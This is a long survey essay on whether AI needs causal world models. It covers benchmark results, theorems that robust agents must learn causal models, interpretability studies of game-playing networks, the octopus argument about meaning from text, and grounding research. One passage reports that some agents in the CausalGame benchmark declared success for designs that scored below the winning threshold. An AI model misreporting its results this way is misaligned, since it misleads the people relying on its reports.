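The two tests used different models, which is part of the explanation. Claude Opus 4.5, which came first on CausalGame, had a multiplier of only 0.12 on TasteVal, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 reached 0.47 and 0.50, so all three were less efficient than the experts. Nobody has published a CausalGame score for Opus 5.5. But Opus 4.7 was about four times as efficient as Opus 4.5 on TasteVal and no better on CausalGame, so skill at one kind of experiment may not carry over to the other.

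TasteVal also gives much better feedback. A researcher can get a reliable score for each attempt, usually within ten minutes, from data similar to those in the final test. Jaffe and Sherburn removed this feedback on four tasks, so the models received no scores, and they were not told exactly how the final score would be calculated. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts never attempted the harder version, so their performance might have fallen as much.

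Even in these favourable conditions, noise was a weakness for Claude Fable 5.1, which had a multiplier of 1.72 and rarely repeated an experiment. The best human experts began by repeating the same experiment to measure how much the results varied, and they later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Rarely repeating experiments does little harm when scores are reliable, but in CausalGame, where results from a batch of 20 drones can easily be misleading, it could lead an agent to submit the wrong design.

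Hidden causes are also less of a danger in TasteVal, because the researcher chooses the data and the training method, and failed attempts are recorded as bad scores. Researchers in much of medicine and social science don't have that control. Patients drop out of trials, often because a treatment isn't working, and an economist can't rerun a recession with a different interest rate. We can learn little from TasteVal's results about how Opus 5.5 would handle evidence like that.

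Finally, the models know a great deal about AI research, and in TasteVal they could search the web for more. That knowledge usually helps. In the antenna trap, by contrast, the ordinary belief that armour protects a machine misleads the agent, as Chen and colleagues intended. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model examine 540 of the models' final submissions for original ideas. Most of the stronger submissions combined published methods, and none contained a component new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, so the tasks may not have required one.

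TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problem to study. Anthropic tested a related skill with *TASTE*, a set of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Models had to identify which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. They did worse than human researchers, who agreed with the preferred answers an estimated 77% of the time. In a discussion of the test, a reader objected that the researchers had been able to talk over their ratings and the models had not. The researchers' agreement was no better than chance before they discussed their ratings.

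## Proofs that capable agents must model their world

Tests such as CausalGame and TasteVal measure how particular models do on particular tasks. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved a result that applies to any agent, however its developers built it. Under certain assumptions, an agent that chooses well after a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

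### Regret and local interventions

Richens and Everitt judge an agent by its regret, which is how much less it earns on average than the best possible policy would. If the best policy earns £10 on average and the agent earns £9, its regret is £1.

The changes they consider are local interventions, which alter a variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is a local intervention, and so is turning it up by two degrees. Adjusting it according to the weather is not, because that would make the weather a new cause of the setting. A mixture of interventions is a random choice among several, with known probabilities. The agent is told which mixture applies but can't practise under it before choosing.

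Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes some side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients to see what has changed. To keep making good decisions, she must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. Richens and Everitt conclude that a medical AI that adapts equally well must know this too.

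### Finding the point where the best choice switches

The proof shows how an observer could work out the causal model from the agent's choices alone. The paper's appendix illustrates this with one yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. In a simplified version with numbers, the agent decides whether to run a machine or shut it down. The hidden variables are whether a cooling fan is on and whether the machine overheats. Running the machine earns £10 if it stays cool and loses £10 if it overheats, while shutting it down earns nothing.

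The observer knows these payoffs but not how the fan affects the machine. She tells the agent that someone will turn the fan off, and the agent shuts the machine down. This shows only that the machine is more likely than not to overheat without the fan.

To learn more, she offers mixtures. With probability q, someone turns the fan off and lets the machine react. Otherwise, someone forces the machine to stay cool. The agent runs the machine when q is 0 and shuts it down when q is 1, so its choice must switch somewhere in between. Suppose it switches at q = 0.625. The two options must be equally good at that point, so

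0.625 × V + 0.375 × 10 = 0

where V is the average payoff from running the machine with the fan off. This makes V equal to −6. If p is the chance of overheating, then 10(1 − p) − 10p = −6, and p = 0.8. From a series of yes-or-no choices, the observer has learned the answer to a level-two question, P(overheats | do(fan off)).

She then does the same with the fan on. If the answer is now 0.1, the fan must affect the temperature. Finally, she leaves the fan alone and finds that the machine overheats 24% of the time. The fan must therefore be off 20% of the time, since 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. She now has the whole causal model.

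The general proof also starts with the variables that directly affect the payoff and works back to their causes. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that, to control the payoff despite disturbances, an agent has to know how these variables affect the payoff, how their causes affect them, and so on.

If the agent isn't perfect, its switching point gives a less precise estimate of p. An agent with a regret of up to £1 could switch anywhere between q = 0.5625 and q = 0.6875, so the observer can infer only that p is between about 0.73 and 0.89. Richens and Everitt proved that the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to regret when regret is small. The observer may miss weak causal links. The theorem also has exceptions, though they have measure zero, like those to the causal hierarchy theorem. For instance, a variable that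 changes how much the payoff varies but not its average doesn't affect the agent's choices, so the observer can't detect it.

### Goals with many steps

A year later, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, kept the environment fixed and varied the agent's goals instead. The environment has a finite set of states, and the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each next state. A goal is a sequence of n subgoals, where n is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a faulty machine step by step or to find an engineer.

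The agent's failure rate, d, limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent. If the best agent achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 achieves it at least 72% of the time.

This proof also relies on the point at which an agent switches its choice. Suppose a robot succeeds in picking up a cup 70% of the time. An observer asks it to make ten attempts and lets it meet the goal either by succeeding at most r times or by succeeding more than r times. The robot has to commit to one option with its first action. When r is 6, it should choose more than six successes, which has a 65% chance. When r is 7, it should switch to at most seven successes, which has a 62% chance. An observer who sees a perfect agent switch at 7 can infer that its success rate is between about 65% and 74%. More attempts would narrow the range.

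An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a given state, the error in the estimate of P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)))

For P = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the bound is about 0.105 at a depth of 51 and 0.053 at a depth of 201. The bound is also about 0.105 for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9, if it keeps to that rate for goals up to a depth of 451. Succeeding occasionally at very long tasks therefore requires as much knowledge as succeeding reliably at shorter ones.

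The bound is less informative for rare events. If P is 0.01, the bound at a depth of 51 is 0.021, about twice the probability. An agent could meet the standard while treating a 1% risk as zero or as 3%, which is a serious error if the event is a fatal drug reaction.

Richens and colleagues proved in a second theorem that their result doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. A robot trying to lift a cup on its next move only has to know which of two grips is more likely to work. It makes the same choice whether the grips succeed 90% and 50% of the time or 9% and 5%, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the probabilities. An agent with a longer goal has to compare, say, the chance of three successes in a row by one route with the chance of a single success by another, and knowing which grip is better isn't enough to do that.

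This partly answers Brooks, who thought robots could do without internal representations. His robot Allen, which steered around obstacles in front of it, was close to the kind of agent to which the result does not apply. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents cannot generalise to long tasks without such representations.

### What the theorems do to the bottleneck claim

Pearl has argued that human-level AI is impossible without causal reasoning. The theorems support the first part of a bottleneck argument, that causal reasoning is necessary, at least for agents that are robust and general in the sense defined. They apply to any architecture and any training method. The first theorem also implies that if the data can't determine whether X causes Y or Y causes X, no training method can produce an agent that chooses well after every change to X and Y.

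The theorems support those who think present methods can learn causal knowledge, because they make broad, robust success evidence that an agent has it. If an LLM agent kept choosing well after a wide range of changes to its environment, a critic who accepted that result could no longer insist that the agent had learned only correlations. The critic would have to predict that the agent would fail after some further change, and researchers could test that prediction.

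Failure is harder to interpret because an agent may know how its world works and still plan badly. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method can underestimate what such an agent knows.

In practice, no test covers all the changes in the first theorem, which include every mixture of local interventions on every variable that matters. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that it can model 55 small worlds after exploring them, but little evidence about whether it understands a hospital. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer changes to have learned part of the causal model, which seems the right way to interpret such scores.

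Transformative AI may not need the full range either. Richens and Everitt mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures accurately but has not improved scientists' understanding of the underlying biochemistry. A collection of such systems might greatly change the economy without any of them being robust in the theorem's sense, as long as people noticed when conditions had changed too much.

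The theorems also don't extend to counterfactuals, the top rung of Pearl's ladder. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved that an agent can perform perfectly on goals like those in the 2025 paper without revealing the answers to counterfactual questions. These proofs therefore don't support the claim that AI needs counterfactual reasoning to act competently.

The 2025 theorem requires less causal knowledge than the 2024 one. It shows that an agent must know what its own actions do, but need not know which of two features of the same state causes the other. If the fan's setting and the machine's temperature always change together within a single step, an agent can plan for any goal in that environment without knowing which causes the other. If someone rewired the fan, the agent would need that knowledge. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes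 strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

### Which assumptions matter

The 2024 proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment in any way that changes the payoff. This is reasonable for a system that classifies X-rays but not for most agents. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which can affect the flow of traffic and the behaviour of other drivers. The restriction turned out not to matter much, since Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved a similar result for agents whose actions do change their environment.

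The 2025 proof assumes an agent that sees everything relevant, never acts at random and stays within its allowed failure rate on every goal the proof uses. Nayebi replaced the last condition with good average performance and also allowed random choices. Richens and colleagues had already found signs that good average performance might be enough. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, their agents failed completely at some goals, yet the recovered probabilities became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

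Hidden information is a more serious problem, since real agents rarely see everything. Nayebi proved that a successful agent in this situation must have a memory that separates histories calling for different predictions. For example, if a patient's rash means one thing after a new drug and another after a walk in the woods, the agent has to remember which of the two preceded the rash. But the agent's success no longer guarantees that anyone could work out from its choices how the hidden parts of the world work.

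Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the recovery result to worlds the agent can only partly observe, but found this "somewhat counterintuitive". The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, a perfect agent might not need to know the underlying world at all.

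Cifuentes also noticed that the proof's goals only require the agent to get its first choice, the bet, right. After that it can wander at random, because with no time limit it will eventually make all the attempts. If the goals rewarded speed, the result might no longer hold.

This makes the theorem harder to apply to real systems. People don't ask a household robot to pick up a cup 50 times and succeed at most 34 times. An agent could be very good at the tasks people do set and bad at tasks like this one, so success at ordinary tasks would not satisfy the theorem's conditions.

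Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent stays within one failure rate everywhere. They proved that if an agent is imperfect, never acts at random and bases each choice only on the current state and its goal, then for any failure rate below 100%, there is a sufficiently deep goal on which it fails more often. The proof doesn't cover agents that remember what they have done, and LLM agents keep a record of their actions, so the result is narrower than their phrase "general agents are not universal" suggests.

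Lu and colleagues instead check an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. In a maze with 625 positions, they placed a key and a door where the agent had passed the check, and it found near-optimal routes to both. When they placed a pen and paper where it had failed, it often got stuck in loops. The check requires a good estimate of the true transition probabilities beforehand, so it can confirm that an agent understands an environment the observer already knows, but it can't reveal how an unfamiliar one works. Lu and colleagues also proved that when an agent performs poorly, an observer can always construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour looks competent, so the agent's behaviour alone can't show what the world is like.

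### Having a model and using it

Both theorems prove that someone could extract a model from the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent uses one. Richens and colleagues explicitly acknowledge this limit of their own result.

A lookup table could satisfy the theorem without doing any reasoning. According to Nayebi, the number of goals that the 2025 proof needs is roughly proportional to the depth times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For 20 states, five actions and a depth of 50, that is about 100,000 goals. A program could store the right bet for each one and then, as Cifuentes showed, move at random. An observer could recover the probabilities from its bets, but the program would be useless for any goal not in the table.

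In this sense even a table of answers contains a world model. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, warns that researchers use the term for many things, from video generators to policies that contain a model only implicitly. For the bottleneck claim, the useful kind is one an agent can apply to new problems. To find out whether a network has that kind, researchers have to look inside it or test it on such problems.

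### Game boards inside a network

In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in Othello, a board game in which players capture discs by trapping them between their own. They gave it only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, and then looked inside the network.

The researchers then trained a second, small program to identify which discs were on which squares from the network's internal activity, and it did so accurately. That alone would not show that Othello-GPT used the information, so they altered the activity to represent a different board. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the new board, even when no real game could have produced that board. Richens and Everitt describe this as behaviour "much like a causal model".

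The result counts against the idea that predicting sequences can teach a network only which symbols tend to follow which. It is still fairly limited, because a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense must predict how a move will change the discs, not just represent where they are. Othello is also a tiny world with exact rules, and every position follows from the moves in the training data.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports something closer to planning in an agent that played Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent's developers had given it no explicit model of the game. The researchers could read from its internal activity where it was going to push the boxes, and they could change its route by changing that activity. This showed that the agent used the information inside it, which the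 theorems alone could not have shown.

### Taxi routes and planetary orbits

Networks can also predict well with a poor model of their world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks almost always proposed legal turns, and they found valid routes between pairs of junctions they had not seen together in training.

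The researchers then tested whether the networks had a consistent map. If two routes end at the same junction, the same turns should be possible afterwards, but the networks often treated such routes differently. When the researchers reconstructed the street map that best fitted the networks' output, it included streets that don't exist, some running over others.

The faulty map made the networks fail more often when they had to take detours. When Vafa and colleagues forced detours at just 1% of turns, the success rate of a network trained on shortest routes fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds.

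This fits the theorems well, since they predict an accurate model only in an agent that copes with a wide range of changes or goals, and this network did not cope with detours. A network trained on random walks through the city handled them far better, presumably because it had seen what happens after a wrong turn. The same kind of network could therefore learn a more robust map from more varied data, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the method itself cannot learn one.

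Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) then studied physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for simple formulas that described its predictions. The formulas looked nothing like Newton's law of gravitation, and they differed between samples of planets.

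The study shows that accurate prediction is weak evidence that a network has found the underlying law. Kepler could predict the planets' positions decades before Newton explained their orbits. But the network may not have failed at anything its original training required. As Nayebi notes, no theorem can guarantee that an agent will draw distinctions that its goals never test, and nothing in the training data showed what would happen if a planet's mass changed or it was pushed off course.

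## The octopus test of understanding from text

A network can predict planetary orbits without having found the law behind them. Similarly, Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that language models learn which words follow which without learning what the words mean. Their argument applies Harnad's symbol grounding problem to networks that learn from enormous amounts of text.

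### Two islanders and an octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

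The octopus handles small talk with little trouble. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it can't try the design. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often wrote in response to similar messages, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and begs for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus must fail here, because useful advice depends on knowing what the words refer to.

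Bender and Koller tried the bear problem on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. One of its answers was to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store. They also had it complete the phrase "Three plus five equals" five times. It produced seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They wrote that this arithmetic problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM".

The argument behind the story has four premises:

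1. To understand an expression is to work out what the speaker intends by it, and such intentions concern something outside language.
2. A language model learns only from form, meaning the marks or sounds themselves.
3. Form alone, in any quantity, carries too little information to recover the link between expressions and intentions.
4. A system without that link cannot keep giving suitable replies to new messages.

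The first three premises imply that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning. With the fourth, they imply that it would eventually fail a sensitive enough test, even one conducted entirely in writing. Only this second conclusion describes a possible bottleneck. If the octopus could advise A as well as B could, A would have no practical reason to care whether it understood her. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes a version in which the islanders might never notice the switch. In that case, whether the messages mean anything to the octopus has no bearing on what it can do.

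The argument is also limited to systems that have only learned to predict text, which is what Bender and Koller mean by "language model." They accept that a model might learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from conversations labeled as successful or unsuccessful. GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, and most LLMs now go through reinforcement learning, so the argument doesn't directly apply to them.

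### Clues in the text

Many critics deny that form carries too little information. In *To Dissect an Octopus*, Michael (2020) imagines that the octopus has learned where every colour word lies on several scales, such as light to dark and warm to cool, without knowing what "light" or "warm" means. It swims ashore, and A shows it something light, something dark, and so on. The octopus can now pick out lavender, although nobody has shown it anything lavender. It must have learned much of the meaning of "lavender" while still under water, and a few demonstrations supplied the rest. Bender agreed in discussion that a small "toe hold" of this kind, combined with the structure of language, could in principle let a learner learn a lot.

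*Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024) compares the octopus to early astronomers, who could watch the planets but not experiment on them. The astronomers made progress by preferring simple theories, and the octopus could likewise look for the simplest account of life on the islands that explains the messages. This shows that learning from form is possible in principle, though the network trained on orbits apparently found no simple theory.

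Computer code is an easier case to analyse. Bender and Koller imagine a model that reads all the Java programs on GitHub but never sees one run, and they think such a model could not work out what a program will do. Critics pointed out that programmers also publish unit tests, which are short checks stating, for example, that a function should return 9 when its input is 3. These tests record what a program does, so the critics argued that the training data is not only form. Bender and Koller accepted the point but said that a developer would have to equip the model to recognise and interpret the tests. Michael doubts this, because training a model to predict the text after "the result for input 3 should equal" already rewards it for working out the result.

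Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied how much a learner could infer from such checks. If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in simple arithmetic, a learner can work out which expressions are equal from a finite number of checks. If values depend on context, as they do for variables in a program or pronouns in English, this can be impossible. In their counterexample, programs report whether a number is below a hidden limit, which may be infinite. Each check covers only one number, so after any finite number of checks the learner still can't tell an infinite limit from one above every number checked.

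Merrill and colleagues take this as support for Bender and Koller. But a learner who could run the programs would have the same problem, because each run tests only one number. The counterexample shows a limit on learning from finitely many examples, and gives no reason to doubt learning from text in particular.

Michael also reports an objection that someone drew from Pearl's work. An octopus that only listens may never learn the causes behind the messages, so its predictions could fail when something rare, such as a bear attack, becomes common. But text can report interventions, as Pearl later conceded. For example, A could write that shortening the rope made the catapult throw further.

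### Meaning from other words or other speakers

Other critics reject the test's definition of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill argued in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022) that a word's meaning comes largely from how the concept it expresses relates to other concepts. On this view, a word can have meaning without referring to anything outside language, and a model can learn much of that meaning from text.

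A different reply accepts that words refer to things in the world but denies that each learner has to recover the link from its own data. The philosopher Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because others in his community could tell them apart. Mandelkern and Linzen argued in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) that a model's words may refer in the same way, since the model learned them from text by people whose words already referred to things.

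Neither reply would help A with the bear. Putnam could talk about elms, but he could not have reliably picked out elm wood for a carpenter. The replies affect whether we should say a model understands, but have little to do with what it can achieve.

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that, under this definition, a translation system could build a rich internal model of the world from language alone, use it to interpret every sentence, and still count as working without meaning. Bender and Koller acknowledge that if models trained only on separate texts in two languages came to translate as well as other models, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggest it might only show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A critic can say the same about any task, but each time they do, fewer tasks are left that require understanding.

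### What later models did with the prompts

GPT-3, released in 2020, had also learned only to predict text. According to Michael, the blogger Gwern Branwen tried several of Bender and Koller's prompts on it. GPT-3 got the arithmetic right and, with some coaxing, gave reasonable advice about the bear. Guerzhoy also cites later work in which small networks learned to add. These results contradict the premise that a system trained only on form can't give suitable replies, at least for arithmetic, where Bender and Koller had made a definite prediction.

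The bear advice is weaker evidence. Michael suspects that GPT-3 was roughly recalling published guidance on wildlife, and Branwen had to word the prompt carefully. But Michael also thinks the original test was unfair to GPT-2, which was trained to continue web text, much of it silly, rather than to give good advice.

Michael stresses that Bender and Koller meant their examples as illustrations and claim only that some test would expose the octopus's lack of understanding. No list of successful tests can refute that claim. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) accepts that the octopus in the story lacks crucial information, but finds "no easy *a priori* reason" to think that models could not learn to understand. A critic who argues for a bottleneck has to say which failures will persist, and the obvious candidates are tasks that depend on the senses.

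### Colours and places inside text-only models

Abdou and colleagues (2021) tested several text-only models on colour, which seems hard to learn from text. They compared how the models' internal states arrange colour words with a colour space in which distance reflects how different two colours look to people. The two arrangements matched significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones.

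Gurnee and Tegmark did something similar with geography in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They recorded the internal activity of Llama 2 models processing place names, and fitted a linear formula that converted the activity into latitude and longitude. On places left out of the fitting, the formula for the largest model accounted for about 90% of the variation in location worldwide, though it did much worse within New York City.

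In both studies, the researchers supplied the true colours or coordinates for the comparison. This linked the model's internal map to the world, much as A did for the octopus on the beach. The results show that a model can learn most of the layout from text, so that only a small link needs to be added. As with Othello-GPT, finding information inside a network does not by itself show that the network uses it.

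*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) offers a related finding in reply to the octopus test. A network trained on text and another trained on images each represent what they have learned as lists of numbers, and a simple linear transformation can closely align the two sets of lists. This bears on another of Bender and Koller's examples, a model that has read English and seen millions of photographs but has never been shown which words go with which pictures. They thought it would have no way to answer a question about a photograph. If text and images have nearly the same structure, a few matched examples might be enough for the model to connect them.

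### Ratings of smell, touch and movement

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of human concepts models recover. They had four models rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales that people had already used. Seven scales, such as how pleasant or exciting something is, didn't ask directly about the senses or movement. Six asked about the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five asked about actions with parts of the body. The human sensory and movement ratings came from *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms*, for which Lynott, Connell and colleagues (2019) surveyed 3,500 people.

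People disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues checked whether a model's ratings matched a typical person's less closely than people's ratings matched one another's. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence of a weaker match.

| Model | Training data | Other scales (7) | Senses (6) | Movement (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
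| GPT-4 | text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Images seemed to help, since GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on scales closely tied to vision, such as how easily people can picture something. How closely a scale was tied to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26% from PaLM to Gemini.

However, GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides its training on images, and companies publish little about how they train such models. Images also can't explain all of the improvement. On taste, the gap with people was 2.79 standard deviations for GPT-3.5 and only 0.05 for GPT-4. Gemini also learned from images, but its gap on taste was 5.03.

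These models do have a sensory gap, but it doesn't look permanent. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which fine-tuning models on some of the human ratings substantially improved their performance. People with bodies have to provide the ratings, but the model needs neither a body nor a camera. It is also unclear how much these ratings matter for practical work. For example, a model could misjudge how much people use their torsos when they handle flowers and still plan a good garden.

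*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on abstract words such as "justice". The models were asked what came to mind for each word, and another model sorted their answers into categories such as sensations, feelings, social matters and mere word associations. The paper then compared the pattern of categories across words with the pattern in people's answers. The best model's correlation with people was about 0.38, while two groups of people would be expected to reach about 0.97. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did, and larger models did no better.

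When the researchers asked for ratings on named scales instead, the best model reached 0.76, compared with about 0.87 for people, and here larger models did better. The models evidently had much of the relevant information but didn't produce it unless asked. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that more text and larger models alone may not close the gap. But models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions were moderately closer to people, so part of the gap comes from that later training. First associations are also a poor guide to competence, since a lawyer who hears "justice" and thinks of "court" before "anger" may still be good at the job.

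### What people born blind know

Adults blind from birth provide another test of how much language can teach. Kim, Elli and Bedny, in *Knowledge of Animal Appearance among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2019), asked 20 of them, along with sighted adults, about the size, height, shape, texture and colour of animals. The two groups agreed substantially on everything except colour.

This is surprising, because sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words. If blind people had learned about animals mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have known colour best. Their answers suggested that they mostly inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. For instance, someone who knows that a bat is a mammal can work out that it has fur.

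Two years later, in *Shared Understanding of Color among Sighted and Blind Adults*, Bedny and other colleagues found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups thought two bananas were more likely than two cars to be the same colour. They also gave similar causal explanations and made similar guesses about the colours of invented objects. Blind people had learned more from language about how colour works than about which things have which colour. People, at least, can learn more from language than associations between words.

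The comparison with language models fails in an important way, because people born blind can touch, hear, smell and move. Xu and colleagues note that what people learn by touch overlaps with what others learn by sight. People born blind also learned their first words with people who were attending to the same things. Bender and Koller cite evidence that this shared attention matters for children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and toddlers didn't learn the name of an object from a speaker behind a screen. A blind adult is therefore more like Harnad's codebreaker than like a learner who starts with symbols alone.

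Language models, however, train on far more language than any child hears from television. Xu and colleagues estimate that GPT-3's training text would take a human 20,000 years to read. The studies of children are good evidence that people need interaction to learn a language from the amount of speech they hear, but they provide little evidence about what a different kind of learner could learn from so much more.

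### What a body might add

The current dispute is less about text alone, since most new models have other sources of information. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) define intelligence by four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that prediction needs no grounding, as LLMs show, while the other three need an environment that responds consistently to the agent's actions. They argue that this environment can be digital.

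Ma and Narayanan give the example of an agent that has to earn a certain amount of money online. It writes and sells software, measures which products pay best, and adjusts its plans. A person passes identity checks and transfers money for it, but contributes no ideas. If they are right, a system that never interacts with anything should fail on causal problems unlike those in its training, and a software agent with good feedback should not have lasting weaknesses in digital work that only a body could fix. The scores on ARC-AGI-3 fit the second prediction. The first is doubtful in its strong form, because Lampinen and colleagues' agents learned from records how to investigate new causal structures, although they had to act when tested.

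Part of the conclusion follows from how Ma and Narayanan define intelligence. They grant that physical intuition may require a body, but reply that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition. This reply doesn't help anyone who wants a robot to do physical work such as plumbing. Ma and Narayanan also think AI will probably reach intelligence first through embodiment, because a rich enough digital environment is hard to build.

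In a paper in *Neuron*, summarised in UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body.’*, Akila Kadambi and colleagues argue that AI models lack "internal embodiment". By this they mean that people constantly monitor internal states such as fatigue and uncertainty, which steer attention and restrain behaviour. They expect AI systems without internal embodiment to make overconfident mistakes, give in to manipulation and behave inconsistently.

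Kadambi and colleagues' main illustration is a picture in which a few dots mark out a moving human figure. Several leading models didn't recognise a person, and one described a constellation. Even the best models failed when the researchers rotated the picture by 20 degrees. The researchers attribute people's success to a lifetime of moving about in a body. But UCLA Health reports that newborns, who have had very little of that experience, recognise such figures. An inborn ability or a lack of similar pictures in the training data could explain the difference between people and models just as well. If further training on dot figures fixed the problem, that would count against the bodily explanation.

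The prediction about overconfidence has more support. In CausalGame, some agents declared success for designs that scored well below the winning threshold. But Kadambi and colleagues' proposed remedy is a set of persistent signals that track a system's uncertainty, confidence and workload, which software can supply. Researchers could test it by adding the signals to one of two otherwise identical models and comparing how often each is confidently wrong. If the signals reduced these errors, that would show that models need better self-monitoring, which is a much smaller requirement than a body.

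Benjamin Spiegel's essay *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025) makes the most direct case for physical interaction. Spiegel argues that developers won't reach AGI by combining models of text, images and other data, and should instead start from interaction with an environment. He thinks a language model can predict text using rules about symbols, without a model of the physical world. He doesn't regard Othello-GPT as a counterexample, because Othello can be played with pen and paper, whereas a task like washing dishes requires physical action.

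His essay predicts failure at tasks such as repairing a car, untying a knot or preparing food. That failure would rule out AGI under definitions that include such tasks, as Spiegel's does, but would leave open whether AI could transform the economy through desk work. The prediction would be wrong if a system built from text, images and recorded movements could do those tasks in places it had never seen.

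## LeCun's case for learning from video

Unlike Spiegel, the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun thinks a machine can learn most of what it needs to know about the physical world by watching video, and can then learn to act with a little practice. He explains why in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview in the journal *Daedalus*. He has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, but he thinks this will take a few conceptual breakthroughs, not just larger versions of current models.

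### Predicting less than everything

An LLM gives a probability to every word that might come next, which is possible because its vocabulary is finite. LeCun argues that nobody can do the same for video. Even a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels has 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible forms. Earlier frames also don't contain enough information to predict most of the detail in a real scene, such as how each leaf will move.

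LeCun's solution is for a network to learn an abstract representation that leaves out unpredictable details, and to make its predictions in that representation. Scientists do the same when they use the gas law PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume, temperature and amount without specifying where the molecules are.

LLMs also face a huge number of possibilities, which weakens the argument from large numbers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible passages of 20 words, and an LLM handles this by predicting one word at a time. A video model can similarly predict one small patch at a time. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps, produce a plausible frame without calculating the probability of every alternative. LeCun knows these methods, and says of the patch approach that "it doesn't work that well". So his case depends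 on whether such models get physics right in practice.

The other half of his argument is about planning. LeCun wants a world model that takes the current state and an imagined action and predicts the next state. A system with such a model can predict the results of different actions and choose a sequence that reaches its goal. LeCun says a "pure LLM" can't search like this and has to be trained for every situation it may meet. He accepts that some systems generate many answers and pick the best, but calls this a very primitive form of search.

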